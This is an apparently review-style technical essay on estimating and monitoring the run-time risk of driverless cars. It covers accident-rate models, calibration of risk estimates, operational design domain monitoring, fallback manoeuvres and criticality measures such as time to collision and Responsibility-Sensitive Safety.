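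The model is a Markov chain, in which the car jumps at random from state to state at fixed average rates. Popov and colleagues estimated these rates from recordings of people driving on multi-lane roads at up to 80 km/h. For example, the recordings contain 2,870 cases in which a car driving fast between intersections began to brake without first slowing below the threshold, which gives a rate of about 171 per hour. In each hazardous state, the car may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it for a while. It may also respond wrongly to a hazard it has detected. The recordings can't show how often these failures lead to accidents, so Popov and colleagues tried a range of values and calculated the probability of an accident over 9,100 hours of driving.

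In one set of runs, the car always responded correctly to a hazard detected in time but overlooked one hazard in 1,000 at first. The probability of a serious accident was 0.1%, and that of a minor one was 0.12%. When the car overlooked one hazard in 10,000, both probabilities were about ten times smaller. In another set, perception was perfect but the driving software failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ in every hazardous state. The probability of a serious accident rose to 1.2%, and that of a minor one to slightly over 2%.

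The averaging equation converts that total probability of a little over 3% in 9,100 hours into an average of roughly 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour. If the failure rate of 10⁻⁵ is also per hour, like the model's other rates, the simulated car must spend about a third of its time braking. That is a lot, probably because the recorded roads were busy. The same software would have a much lower accident rate on an empty motorway.

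Exposure also explains why the same fault matters more in some places than in others. At high speed, a given probability of overlooking hazards led to more serious accidents between intersections than at them. At low speed, it led to more minor accidents at intersections. Popov and colleagues suggest that developers should first improve perception for fast driving between intersections. Developers could not have identified this priority from a single failure probability for the whole car.

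They also conclude that the driving software's failures matter far more than late detection. This is less convincing as a general finding, because it depends largely on the values they chose. In the runs that combine both kinds of failure, the car overlooks at most one hazard in 10,000, and after a late detection its software fails at a rate of at most 10⁻³. The product is at most 10⁻⁷, which is necessarily small compared with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ or even 10⁻⁶ for hazards detected in time. The runs also assume that no accident happens while the car is still overlooking the hazard, which would not hold if a child stepped out 10 metres ahead.

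The model is useful for its intended purpose of helping designers divide a permitted accident probability among components. Popov and colleagues regard short-term accident prediction as complementary, since it could supply the accident probabilities that their model takes as given. But for that to work, both must divide driving into the same states. The model treats a car passing the parked van at 30 km/h without braking as being in a non-hazardous state, with an accident rate of zero until someone steps out. If the car then hit that person, the collision would count as minor, because the model considers only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles. A run-time monitor needs a state for "passing something that could hide a person", and developers would need to know how much time the car spends in it.

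### What else has to match

Utne (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems*, calls for measures that cover both "instantaneous" and "long-term" risk, combine information about place and time, and account for uncertainty. Utne is concerned with supervisory risk control, in which an autonomous system's planning software uses a risk model to choose actions, and a human supervisor uses the same kind of information to follow what is happening. *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making*, which compares three measures for a surface vessel that follows an underwater vehicle, also starts from the need for a figure that a control system can use directly. Such a figure may not be comparable with a long-run limit, even if it is in the right units.

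One difference between instantaneous and long-run risk is whether they assume exposure to the hazard. *Risk Metrics*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines two measures of the yearly risk of death near a dangerous installation. Individual risk applies to a particular person and depends on how long that person is exposed. Localised risk applies to an unprotected person who never leaves a given spot. If the localised risk is one in 10,000 a year, someone equally unprotected who spends a fifth of the year there has a risk of about one in 50,000. Instantaneous risk resembles localised risk because it assumes the car is beside the van, while long-run risk resembles individual risk.

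The horizon still matters after an engineer converts a probability into a rate. A one-in-a-million chance of an injury in the next five seconds averages 720 injuries per million hours. If the whole chance falls in the fifth second, when the car draws level with the van, the rate in that second is 3,600 per million hours, and a monitor with a four-second horizon reports zero.

Many run-time figures leave out severity. Eggert and Puphal deliberately estimate only the probability of an event. *Intersection Warning System for Occlusion Risks using Relational Local Dynamic Maps* (2023) describes a system that warns drivers about traffic they can't see. It combines a similar probability with the predicted damage, so its result is an expected harm. Expected harm is suitable for comparing two paths, but Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, object to treating the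 product of probability and damage as the risk. The product equates a small chance of a disaster with a large chance of minor harm, which they call "clearly not the same thing at all". They would instead list what can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A car whose developers use a quantitative risk norm can similarly estimate a separate h for each class of injury and compare it with the limit for that class.

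Risk estimates also differ in what they assume about future reactions, and this difference is the hardest to see in the final number. A fleet's crash record reflects all the times the car or someone else braked or swerved in time, while a run-time estimate may assume that everyone carries on at constant speed. The gap can be large. When de Gelder and colleagues simulated adaptive cruise control, removing the backup driver made the risk 40 times as high. Weglian notes that in nuclear plants too, precautions such as briefing operators before a risky job should lower the actual risk even if the calculated figure stays the same.

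Eggert and Puphal account for reactions with an "escape rate", the rate of events that invalidate the current prediction. If two cars are on course to collide in ten seconds and the escape rate is 0.5 per second, the chance that both will still be on course by then is exp(−5), or 0.7%. For a collision two seconds away, it is 37%. Dangers further in the future therefore count for less, without a sharp cut-off at a chosen horizon.

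Eggert and Puphal tested the resulting score on 14 real crashes from a German accident database and on two altered versions of each, a near miss and a safe pass. With the alarm set at 0.7, the score gave an average of 1.46 seconds' warning of crashes between cars in line and 1.14 seconds' warning at intersections. A simpler score, based on the time and distance of closest approach, gave less than half a second in both. In the 28 cases without a crash, the new score raised 3 false alarms and the simpler one raised 13. These results are promising for a warning system, but the test was small and didn't isolate the effect of the escape rate. Eggert and Puphal chose the score's settings themselves, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that seven in ten such situations end in a crash, and the score isn't comparable with a limit on injuries.

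### Whose estimate is the risk?

Even if all these choices match, two observers may estimate the risk from the van differently. The car cannot see behind the van, so it gives a moderate figure. A woman on the opposite pavement can see behind it. If nobody is there, she puts the risk at almost zero. If she sees a boy chasing a ball towards the road, she may put it close to 1.

Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was safe to put his hand in his mailbox, because he didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake there. They conclude that risk is relative to the observer, and that any supposed "absolute risk" is somebody else's perceived risk. Requiring estimates to be calibrated still rules out most of them. Calibration means, for example, that harm follows in one in 100,000 of the cases given a probability of one in 100,000.

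Suppose cars pass 100,000 vans like this one, always at 30 km/h, and one pass ends in an injury. Someone is waiting behind the van on ten of the passes, and on one of those ten the person steps out in front of the car. With these invented figures, three calibrated observers could give very different estimates.

| Observer | Estimates over 100,000 passes | Average | Total squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
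| The car, with no view behind the van | 0.00001 every time | 0.00001 | 1.0 |
| Someone who can see behind the van | 0.1 on ten passes, 0 on the rest | 0.00001 | 0.9 |
| Someone who also knows who will step out | 1 on one pass, 0 on the rest | 0.00001 | 0 |

The averages agree because of the law of total expectation:

E[P(harm | information)] = P(harm)

The average of an observer's probabilities, taken over everything the observer might learn, equals the overall probability. If a car passes such a van once in 100 hours, all three sets of estimates imply the same contribution to the car's long-run risk, 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour. Developers can therefore compare a long-run limit with estimates from a car that has little information or one that has a lot, as long as the estimates are calibrated and the car drives the same way in both cases.

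Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, makes the same point with weather forecasters. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is right on average, and so is one who foresees the weather perfectly and gives only 0 or 100%. Dawid therefore proposes a stricter check, which tests the forecasts on any group of days that the forecaster's own information could pick out, such as Tuesdays after two days of rain. Two forecasters who use the same information and pass all such checks must, in the long run, give almost identical forecasts. So the risk given a particular set of information is more than a matter of opinion. But this long-run result does not fix the probability for any single day, or for any single pass beside a van.

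Choosing what information to use is a separate problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that, contrary to a common assumption, a score calibrated for a group need not give the right probability for each member. Any case belongs to many groups, and each may give a different figure. The car could count the van among all parked vehicles, all parked vehicles in the rain, or all parked vehicles near a school at closing time. These groups could give three different estimates for the same pass, each calibrated for its own group.

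More information is better if the car can use it correctly. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that a correct forecast based on more information gets a better average score than one based on less, unless the extra information doesn't change the forecast. Squared error, used in the table, is one such score. The view behind the van improves the total by only a tenth, which shows how weak the evidence can be when harm is rare.

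*Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) explains that an earlier and a later forecast of the same event can both be calibrated, with the later one doing better because it uses more information. As the car approaches the van, its risk estimate for that pass may jump up or down, but the average change should be zero. If the estimate rises on average, the early estimates are too low, and the car is learning about the danger later than it should.

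Dawid advises using the more detailed information when it is available, while accepting that detailed estimates are harder to make valid. For a decision on the road, the relevant risk is then the best calibrated estimate the car can make from its sensors and maps. The woman's estimate would be better, but the car can't act on it unless she can pass it on. A car that cannot tell a parked van from an empty kerb might have perfectly calibrated estimates for the street as a whole, but investigators can still ask whether it should have had better sensors, or whether, as in Santa Monica, the school and the time of day were reason enough to slow down.

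### Once the car acts on its estimates

The agreement between the three observers depends on every car passing the van at 30 km/h regardless of what anyone knows. If the woman could signal to the car, it could stop on the ten passes when someone is waiting and prevent the one injury. Without her signal, it would have to slow down on all 100,000 passes to get a similar benefit. What the car knows would then change how it drives, and so change the long-run injury rate. The law of total expectation still holds for each way of driving, but it doesn't connect an estimate made for one with the injuries that occur under another.

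The error can be serious. Suppose the car in the 99%/1% example learns to slow from 30 to 20 km/h in its bad state, which cuts the rate of serious injury there from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Driving more slowly also keeps it in that state 50% longer, or about 1.5% of its time. Its actual long-run risk falls to 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. But if the monitor keeps reporting the rate for 30 km/h, its reports will average 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The fleet would then appear to have exceeded its limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷, even though its risk has fallen by about a third.

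The reports are wrong because they combine the time spent driving the new way with the danger of driving the old way. To get a figure comparable with the long-run limit, the monitor has to estimate the risk of what the car will actually do, including how it will react if someone appears. The planner still needs a separate estimate for each speed it considers so that it can choose between them. The car should record the estimate for the speed it chooses so that developers can later compare it with what happened. They cannot check the estimates for the rejected speeds this way.

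## The safe operating envelope and what it means to leave it

Every estimate of a car's present risk relies on models of how the car brakes, what its sensors can detect and how other people move. Developers can test those models only under some of the conditions the car might meet. The safe operating envelope is the set of conditions and system states in which the evidence for safety holds. Engineers draw the envelope's boundary in four ways, and a car can be inside one boundary and outside another.

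### Four boundaries

Developers declare the operational design domain (ODD) in advance. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) treats this declaration as a set of statements about attributes such as road type or weather. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), Loba, Graubohm and colleagues use the example of driverless trucks that run between logistics hubs. The trucks' ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall.

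To monitor its ODD, a truck must measure each attribute, compare it with the permitted values and respond if one is out of range. Loba and colleagues make each step a separate claim in the safety case, because each can fail separately. A truck might mistake heavy snow for light snow, or recognise heavy snow and still not stop. They suggest tracking how often trucks in service miss heavy snowfall and, when trucks do detect it, how often the resulting manoeuvre ends in a stable stop. Some attributes are hard to measure with a simple sensor. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses vision-language models, which relate images to text, to recognise attributes in driving scenes, so the monitor is also a learned component with its own limits.

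The restricted operational domain is the part of the operational design domain (ODD) that a car can still handle after a fault. If a sensor failure shortens the car's detection range, the car may still handle slow streets but not motorways. Monitoring whether the car is within this restricted domain requires information about its components as well as its surroundings.

A physical boundary separates the states from which the car can still avoid harm from those in which it can't. Control theorists call the set of recoverable states the viability kernel. As *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out, it isn't enough to check that the car has not yet hit anything, because it may already be unable to stop in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) illustrates this with a car heading for a wall. If the car is a distance d from the wall and can brake at a rate a, its highest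 recoverable speed is

v = √(2ad)

The highest recoverable speed for the car beside the van, with a person 10 metres ahead, is about 32 km/h on dry tarmac and 26 km/h on wet, allowing for brake delay. At 30 km/h in the rain, the car can therefore be inside its ODD but past this boundary.

A monitor can compare the car's speed with this limit many times a second, and a safety filter can override the planner before the car crosses it. But *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that such a filter gives no guarantee if a sudden change, such as another vehicle cutting in, puts the car into an unrecoverable state. The boundary also depends on what the car assumes about other people. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) compares several such assumptions. Suppose our car is 5 metres behind another, both travelling at 72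 km/h. Our car can stop without a collision if the car ahead keeps its speed. But if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, ours travels 10 metres before its brakes engage, and a collision may be inevitable.

Finally, a learned component has a range of inputs for which developers have trained and tested it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector for the European market to explain how this range differs from the ODD. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may include too few examples for the detector to learn it. The detector may also fail on a sign that the training images covered, because the training process left a gap in what the detector learned.

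Out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input differs substantially from the training data. It can catch problems that a list of permitted roads and weather would miss, such as a camera that has started producing blurred images. However, it doesn't directly measure whether the component will make a mistake.

### How far the boundaries differ

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors for a program that finds the runway in images taken during an aircraft's landing. The program's ODD limits the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft must be within 3 nautical miles and approach at an angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. The ODD also requires clear daylight and a fully visible runway. Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic images in the standard training set met the position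 and attitude limits, and Dario and colleagues discarded the rest before training.

Dario and colleagues' ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude. Their out-of-distribution monitor compares the image's brightness, colour saturation, complexity and number of edges with those of the training images. A third monitor checks whether values inside the neural network differ from those that accompany correct detections. They tested all three on 2,212 images of 79 new runways. The program made an error on 20% of these images, by a strict standard of accuracy. The table converts the published results into error rates.

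| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position and attitude (ODD) | 20.5% | 22% | 20% |
| Image properties (out-of-distribution) | 19.1% | 21% | 20% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 38% | 18% |
| All three together | 40.8% | 24% | 18% |

Only about 5% of the images fell outside both the position limits and the normal range of image properties, so the two boundaries hardly coincide. Neither boundary predicts the program's errors well, since the error rate was almost the same inside and outside it. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, but rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41%. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

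The out-of-distribution monitor did much better on badly corrupted images. When the researchers added a medium level of random noise, the program made errors on 60% of the images, and the monitor rejected every one. The ODD monitor could not detect this problem, because noise does not change the aircraft's position. It also could not detect fog, which the written ODD excludes, because the data set has no weather readings.

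In medium fog, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected 76% of the images that the program got wrong and 79% of those it got right. It was therefore fairly good at enforcing the ban on fog, but it did not help predict which foggy images the program would get wrong.

### Leaving the envelope is not the same as being in danger

Suppose a car's operational design domain (ODD) covers mapped roads in anything up to moderate rain. The car can be inside or outside the ODD, and its present risk can be high or low in either case.

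| | Low present risk | High present risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the ODD | Driving at 30 km/h along a dry, empty street | Passing the van at 30 km/h in the rain as school ends |
| Outside the ODD | Crossing an empty, unmapped car park at walking pace | Driving at 80 km/h in heavy snow, in traffic that the sensors can barely detect |

An ODD monitor would miss the danger beside the van and raise an alarm in the car park, while a good risk monitor would do the opposite. The physical boundary is more closely tied to danger, because a car that has crossed it will collide if the boundary's assumptions are correct. But the collision may be very gentle, and the assumptions may be pessimistic. Most drivers who follow too closely don't crash, because the car ahead doesn't brake suddenly.

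The table describes risk as a well-informed observer would judge it. The car has only its own estimate, which may be badly wrong outside the envelope. Suppose heavy snow prevents the car's perception software from detecting pedestrians. If the risk monitor relies on the same software, it will report a low risk because the road appears to be empty, even though the car is now more likely to hit someone.

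The main argument for treating an exit from the envelope as an alarm, whatever the risk score, is that the score is useful evidence only where developers have checked it against actual outcomes. If they checked it only inside the envelope, a low score outside is weak evidence that the car can safely continue as before. Even if the estimates were perfectly calibrated over 100,000 passes in the rain, they could still be wrong in snow.

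This rule could cause many needless stops. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) acknowledges that ODDs only approximate the real conditions. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, imagine an ODD that requires humidity below 90%. When humidity is close to that limit, a car could cross the boundary repeatedly without any real change in danger. In the landing experiment, the program was right on 78% of the images that the ODD monitor rejected. Rejecting an image may do little harm if another arrives a moment later, but an unnecessary stop on a motorway could hurt someone.

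Exit alarms can also be wrong. *Defining Operational Conditions* leaves out learned out-of-distribution detectors because they would need their own training and assurance, including another ODD. A detector trained without examples of snow might not flag a snowy scene as unfamiliar.

There is still a convincing case for an alarm when the car leaves the envelope, but the car need not stop every time. On most streets, slowing down reduces the danger whether or not the risk model is right. Developers can also set the alarm threshold some way inside the conditions they have tested, which would leave time for a gradual response. Requiring a clear improvement before the car resumes normal driving would prevent it from switching rapidly back and forth at the boundary.

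### Narrowing the domain after a fault

A fixed ODD doesn't reflect a car's current condition. Colwell, in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, a 2018 thesis, proposes changing the car's internal description of its ODD as its capabilities change. The aim is to keep as much of the car's function as possible after a failure. As an example, suppose a fault cuts the distance at which the car can detect a stationary obstacle from 100 to 40 metres on a wet motorway. Colwell's design would deal with this in four steps:

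1. Health monitors detect the fault and report the shorter range.
2. A manager calculates the new limits. With the braking figures used for the van, the car can stop within 40 metres on a wet road from at most 58 km/h, down from 95 km/h with the full range. The manager therefore removes faster wet roads from the permitted domain.
3. A domain monitor compares the new limits with the present conditions. Traffic is moving at 90 km/h, so the car is now outside its restricted domain.
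4. A supervisor selects an operating mode, such as leaving at the next exit or making an emergency stop.

On a residential street, the same fault would leave the car inside the restricted domain, so it could finish its trip. A rule that stopped the car after any sensor fault would end that trip unnecessarily. Colwell implemented the approach on a research vehicle at the University of Waterloo, which shows that it is feasible. But the approach's safety depends on the health monitors detecting every important fault. If a sensor stops detecting dark objects but otherwise appears to work, the permitted domain will stay too wide.

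In *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) object to designs that treat monitoring as a separate layer that can only trigger a fallback. They want the planner to use information about the car's remaining abilities too, so that it can avoid a difficult manoeuvre before an emergency develops. They say Colwell's work left this link between monitoring and planning for later. They accept that a separate fallback may still be necessary, because a planner's tactical decisions can take seconds and some faults require a much faster response.

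Developers have to decide early how much a car should be able to do after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, point out that a car that must continue driving may need different hardware from one that only has to stop. A run-time supervisor can't keep the car going to the next exit if the necessary sensors share a power supply that has just failed.

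### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

Engineers sometimes use mathematical verification to prove that a system will stay safe, but the guarantee applies only if the proof's assumptions are true. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitors that estimate the probability that those assumptions still hold. Their example is an underwater vehicle that must follow a pipeline on the seabed and avoid obstacles without losing track of it.

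The proof always assumes that the vehicle started in a state that the verification covered, that it responds to commands as its model predicts, and that its estimates of its distance and heading relative to the pipe are accurate to within a set error. Other assumptions apply only in some situations. If the vehicle has detected no obstacle, the proof also assumes that it has not missed one. If it has detected an obstacle, the proof assumes that the obstacle is real and that the estimated distance to it is accurate. Working out which assumptions matter at a given moment prevents the monitor from raising an alarm about an irrelevant one.

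The monitor then has to combine its confidence in each assumption. Suppose there are four assumptions, each 95% likely to hold. If they are independent, the probability that all four hold is 81%. But a strong current or a cloud of sediment can affect several at once. Without knowing how the assumptions are related, we can say only that the probability is between 80% and 95%. Ruchkin and colleagues plan to model these relationships explicitly, using training data and simulations.

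If the proof is sound, the confidence figures are calibrated and the list of assumptions is complete, the resulting figure is a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe. It is a lower bound because the vehicle may well remain safe after an assumption fails. For example, a wrong distance estimate may not matter if the obstacle is far away. A confidence of 80% therefore means that the risk of failure is at most 20%.

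This bound is much too loose to compare with most safety limits. To show by this method that the risk is below one in a million, the monitor would need at least 99.9999% confidence that all the relevant assumptions hold, which would be very hard to justify from a few blurry sonar images. Ruchkin and colleagues present a plan rather than a tested system, but their approach could still help a vehicle decide when to stop relying on a proof.

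### After the exit

After leaving its safe operating envelope, a driverless car normally switches to a fallback, usually a minimal risk manoeuvre, which aims to bring the car to its minimal risk condition. Brettin and colleagues emphasise that the risk remaining in this condition may be higher than anyone would accept. They distinguish it from a safe state, in which the risk is not unreasonable.

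The fallback may depend on the same software that can no longer handle the conditions. Brettin and colleagues consider a car that asks a remote operator to drive it through a construction site outside its ODD. If the connection fails, the car has to stop by itself in conditions its driving software was not designed for, with unpredictable results. A similar problem arises if the car leaves its ODD without detecting it. It may drive normally for some time, but if a fault then occurs, it may have no dependable way to stop.

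Braking in a straight line is not a good general fallback for a remotely driven car that loses its connection. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers simulated this on an urban road with another vehicle behind the car. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that the fallback could be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues now propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle has a dedicated system that can carry out a suitable minimal risk manoeuvre without the operator. This condition is sensible, but it limits how far remote driving can extend the ODD, since the dedicated system must also handle the construction site.

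*When Stopping Fails* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind the usual approach: that less movement means less risk, and that surrounding traffic will adapt to a stationary vehicle. Both are doubtful on a motorway. *Automated vehicles* (2026) recommends giving a car that has stopped in a motorway lane a strong incentive to reach the shoulder or rejoin traffic. Moving again can also be dangerous, because other drivers may expect the car to stay where it is, and the original fault could make it swerve into a faster lane.

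How long the danger lasts can matter as much as its rate. Suppose a damaged car could either continue for two minutes to the next exit or stop in its lane and wait 30 minutes for recovery. If both options had an illustrative rate of one serious injury per 1,000 hours, the risk would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ for continuing and 5 × 10⁻⁴ for stopping, or 15 times as much. Stopping would be safer only if its hourly rate were less than one-fifteenth of the rate for continuing.

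### How much risk is acceptable during an exit?

The German rules give developers little help with this choice. The Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle to put itself into a risk-minimising state when it reaches a system limit or the edge of its operating range, or when a fault impairs its driving. Brettin and colleagues argue that this wording seems to require a minimal risk manoeuvre, which makes it unclear whether the vehicle may instead ask a remote operator to help it continue.

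The implementing regulation adds that a vehicle must be "immediately removed from the public traffic space" if its risk-minimal state endangers traffic or disrupts its flow. In their review of the regulations, Nolte and colleagues call this contradictory, because a risk-minimal state always leaves some risk. Read literally, the rule could require removing any stopped vehicle, however small the danger. It is reasonable to want to keep driverless cars from sitting in live lanes for hours, but without a threshold, a developer can't tell which stops are acceptable, or whether the danger of moving the car again would justify leaving it in place.

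Participants in the 2024 seminar described by Troubitsyna and colleagues called for a common understanding of risk acceptance during ODD exits. It would have to cover how often exits happen as well as how dangerous each one is. If the damaged car's fleet had one such exit per 1,000 hours, always stopping in the lane would add 5 × 10⁻⁷ serious injuries per hour to its long-run risk, two and a half times the entire limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ used in the earlier example. Driving on to the next road exit would add 3.3 × 10⁻⁸, about a sixth of the limit. A safety case that counted only the hours inside the ODD would leave out this added risk in both cases.

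The seminar also identified poorly specified and inconsistent ODDs as a critical problem for the industry. For example, one company may exclude heavy rain from its ODD and count a stop in a downpour as an exit, while another includes heavy rain and counts the same stop as normal driving. The first company could then report a lower injury rate just because its ODD is narrower, unless both companies include the risk from exits in their totals.

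## Estimating risk over the next few seconds from motion

A car needs an estimate of the immediate danger whether or not it is inside its safe operating envelope. It can calculate one from the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it, which it measures many times a second. *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026) lists 43 measures of how critical a traffic situation is, ranging from a single division to simulations of many possible futures.

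### Time to collision, required braking and time to react

The best-known measure is time to collision:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

If the car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), 40 metres behind another travelling at 20 m/s, the closing speed is 10 m/s. The time to collision is therefore 4 seconds, assuming both vehicles keep their speed and stay in lane. Engineers disagree about which values count as dangerous, and the thresholds Westhofen lists range from 1 to 3 seconds. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), countless situations with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and such measures are reliable for ranking situations but not for estimating absolute risk.

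Required braking is the constant deceleration that would just prevent the collision. If the vehicle ahead keeps its speed,

required braking = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

In the example, the car needs to brake gently, at 1.25 m/s². Dividing this by the braking available gives the share of its braking ability that the car needs. The share is 18% on a dry road, where the car can brake at 7 m/s², and 31% on a wet road, where it can brake at 4 m/s². Once the share reaches 100%, braking alone cannot prevent the collision. *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) extends the idea to steering by finding the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that would keep the vehicles apart.

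Time to react is how long the car can keep its current motion and still avoid the collision by braking, steering or accelerating. With its half-second brake delay, the car in the example needs a gap of about 12 metres to slow to 20 m/s on a dry road. It will reach that gap in 2.8 seconds. If it could still steer around the other vehicle after that, its time to react is longer. Time to react is more useful than time to collision for deciding when to act, but calculating it requires knowing how well the car can actually brake, steer and accelerate.

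All three measures can miss the danger of following too closely. Suppose two vehicles are travelling at 30 m/s, 10 metres apart. The closing speed is zero, so the time to collision is infinite and the required braking is zero. The vehicle ahead then brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 56 metres. The vehicle behind travels 15 metres before its brakes engage and needs another 64 metres to stop, so it would have needed a gap of 23 metres. With a gap of only 10 metres, it hits the vehicle ahead after about 2.3 seconds, at a closing speed of 21 km/h.

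Time headway, the gap divided by the following car's speed, does reveal this danger. *Vehicle Following Distance Violation Detection with City Surveillance Cameras* explains that a short headway can be dangerous even when time to collision is undefined. The headway here is a third of a second. According to Westhofen, drivers risk a fine below 0.9 seconds in Germany and below 0.4 seconds in Austria.

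### A minimum distance

A following distance can be justified by working out what the vehicle ahead might do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. For two vehicles travelling in the same direction, the minimum gap is

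d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

where v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead, and ρ is the response time. The rule assumes that the car behind may accelerate at up to a during the response time and then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than B. The first three terms give the distance that the car behind travels before stopping. The last gives the stopping distance of the vehicle ahead.

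For two vehicles at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 7 and B = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 28 metres. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, describes a version in which the car behind brakes comfortably instead of as hard as it can. If comfortable braking means 4 m/s², the minimum gap rises to 79 metres. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long.

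If the gap is too small, the car must make a "proper response", in this case braking. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses formal verification to prove that vehicles obeying the rule will not collide in its model, but the proof depends on the assumed limits. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* deliberately excludes some physically possible events, such as a comet hitting the vehicle ahead and stopping it instantly. A more ordinary exception is a vehicle ahead that runs into a stationary truck and stops much faster than it could by braking.

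The rule gives only a yes or a no, so a gap of 2 metres fails the 28-metre test just as a gap of 27 metres does. The missing distance could serve as a margin, but it would not show how likely the vehicle ahead is to brake hard. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) explains that the rule aims to guarantee that a car will not cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. Injuries in crashes that someone else causes still count towards the fleet's long-run risk.

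### The Instantaneous Safety Metric

Every, Barickman and colleagues presented the Instantaneous Safety Metric at a US road-safety conference in 2017, in *A Novel Method to Evaluate the Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles*. The metric accounts for everything that the vehicles in a scene could physically do. It is meant to give the probability, at any moment of ordinary driving, that a collision will become unavoidable.

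The method has four steps:

1. For each vehicle, choose a set of possible accelerations, combining braking or speeding up with steering, within the grip of its tyres.
2. Use a simple vehicle model to project where each choice would take it. The model needs only properties that an observer could estimate from outside, such as the wheelbase.
3. Make a table with a row for each choice by the other driver and a column for each choice by the car under test. Mark every cell in which the two vehicles would touch at some point.
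4. Classify the situation. One marked cell makes a collision possible. A fully marked row makes the situation critical, because the other driver can now cause a collision that the car cannot escape. If every cell is marked, a collision is imminent.

Extra vehicles make the table grow quickly. With 100 choices each, three other vehicles produce a million rows.

To get a probability, engineers must also know how likely the other driver is to make each choice. The metric is the sum of the probabilities of the fully marked rows. If the only fully marked row is the one for the hardest possible braking, and drivers brake that hard on one occasion in 10,000, the metric is 10⁻⁴. Every and colleagues were still developing these probabilities, so their worked cases only classify the situation.

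One case uses the same speeds as above, 30 and 20 m/s, but assumes that both vehicles can brake at 8.8 m/s². The method classifies the situation as critical when the gap has shrunk to 34 metres. At that point the time to collision is still 3.4 seconds and the required braking is only 1.5 m/s², so neither simpler measure would usually cause concern. Part of this early warning comes from an error in the equation, which lets the vehicle ahead go on decelerating after it has stopped, so it reverses towards the car. If it stayed where it stopped, the gap would become critical at 28 metres, with a time to collision of 2.8 seconds.

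The worked cases also leave out any delay before the car brakes. This matters in the car-following example, where both vehicles travel at 30 m/s. Without the half-second delay, the car behind would need a gap of only 8 metres, so the method would not classify its actual gap of 10 metres as critical. Adding a delay would fix this, and the general approach still has an advantage over time to collision because it accounts for what the other driver could do next.

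### Predicting many possible paths

Westhofen describes a worst-case time to collision, which uses the earliest collision that any possible pair of paths would produce. It misses very little, but it raises many false alarms because other drivers usually behave much less dangerously than they could. Probabilistic methods try to avoid these false alarms by giving each path a probability.

In *Using Time-to-React based on Naturalistic Traffic Object Behavior*, Wagner, Groh and colleagues estimate risk over the next few seconds in recorded test drives. They use data from a large field trial to estimate how drivers' acceleration and turning change over the next second. They then simulate 100 paths for each nearby vehicle, assuming the automated car follows its plan. In their example, another vehicle is alongside at 14 m/s and beginning to turn towards the car's lane. Of its 100 paths, 86 lead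 to a collision within three seconds.

That does not mean the risk is 86%, because the paths are not equally likely and the car could still avoid many of the collisions. Wagner and colleagues therefore multiply each path's probability by a weight that depends on the time to react, and add up the results. The weight is 1 if the car has too little time to respond, and falls to 0 if it has plenty. If the weight falls in a straight line from 1 at 0.5 seconds to 0 at 3 seconds, a path with a probability of 5% and a time to react of 0.8 seconds has a weight of 0.88 and adds 4.4% to the total. Wagner and colleagues call the total a threat level and warn against reading it as a collision probability.

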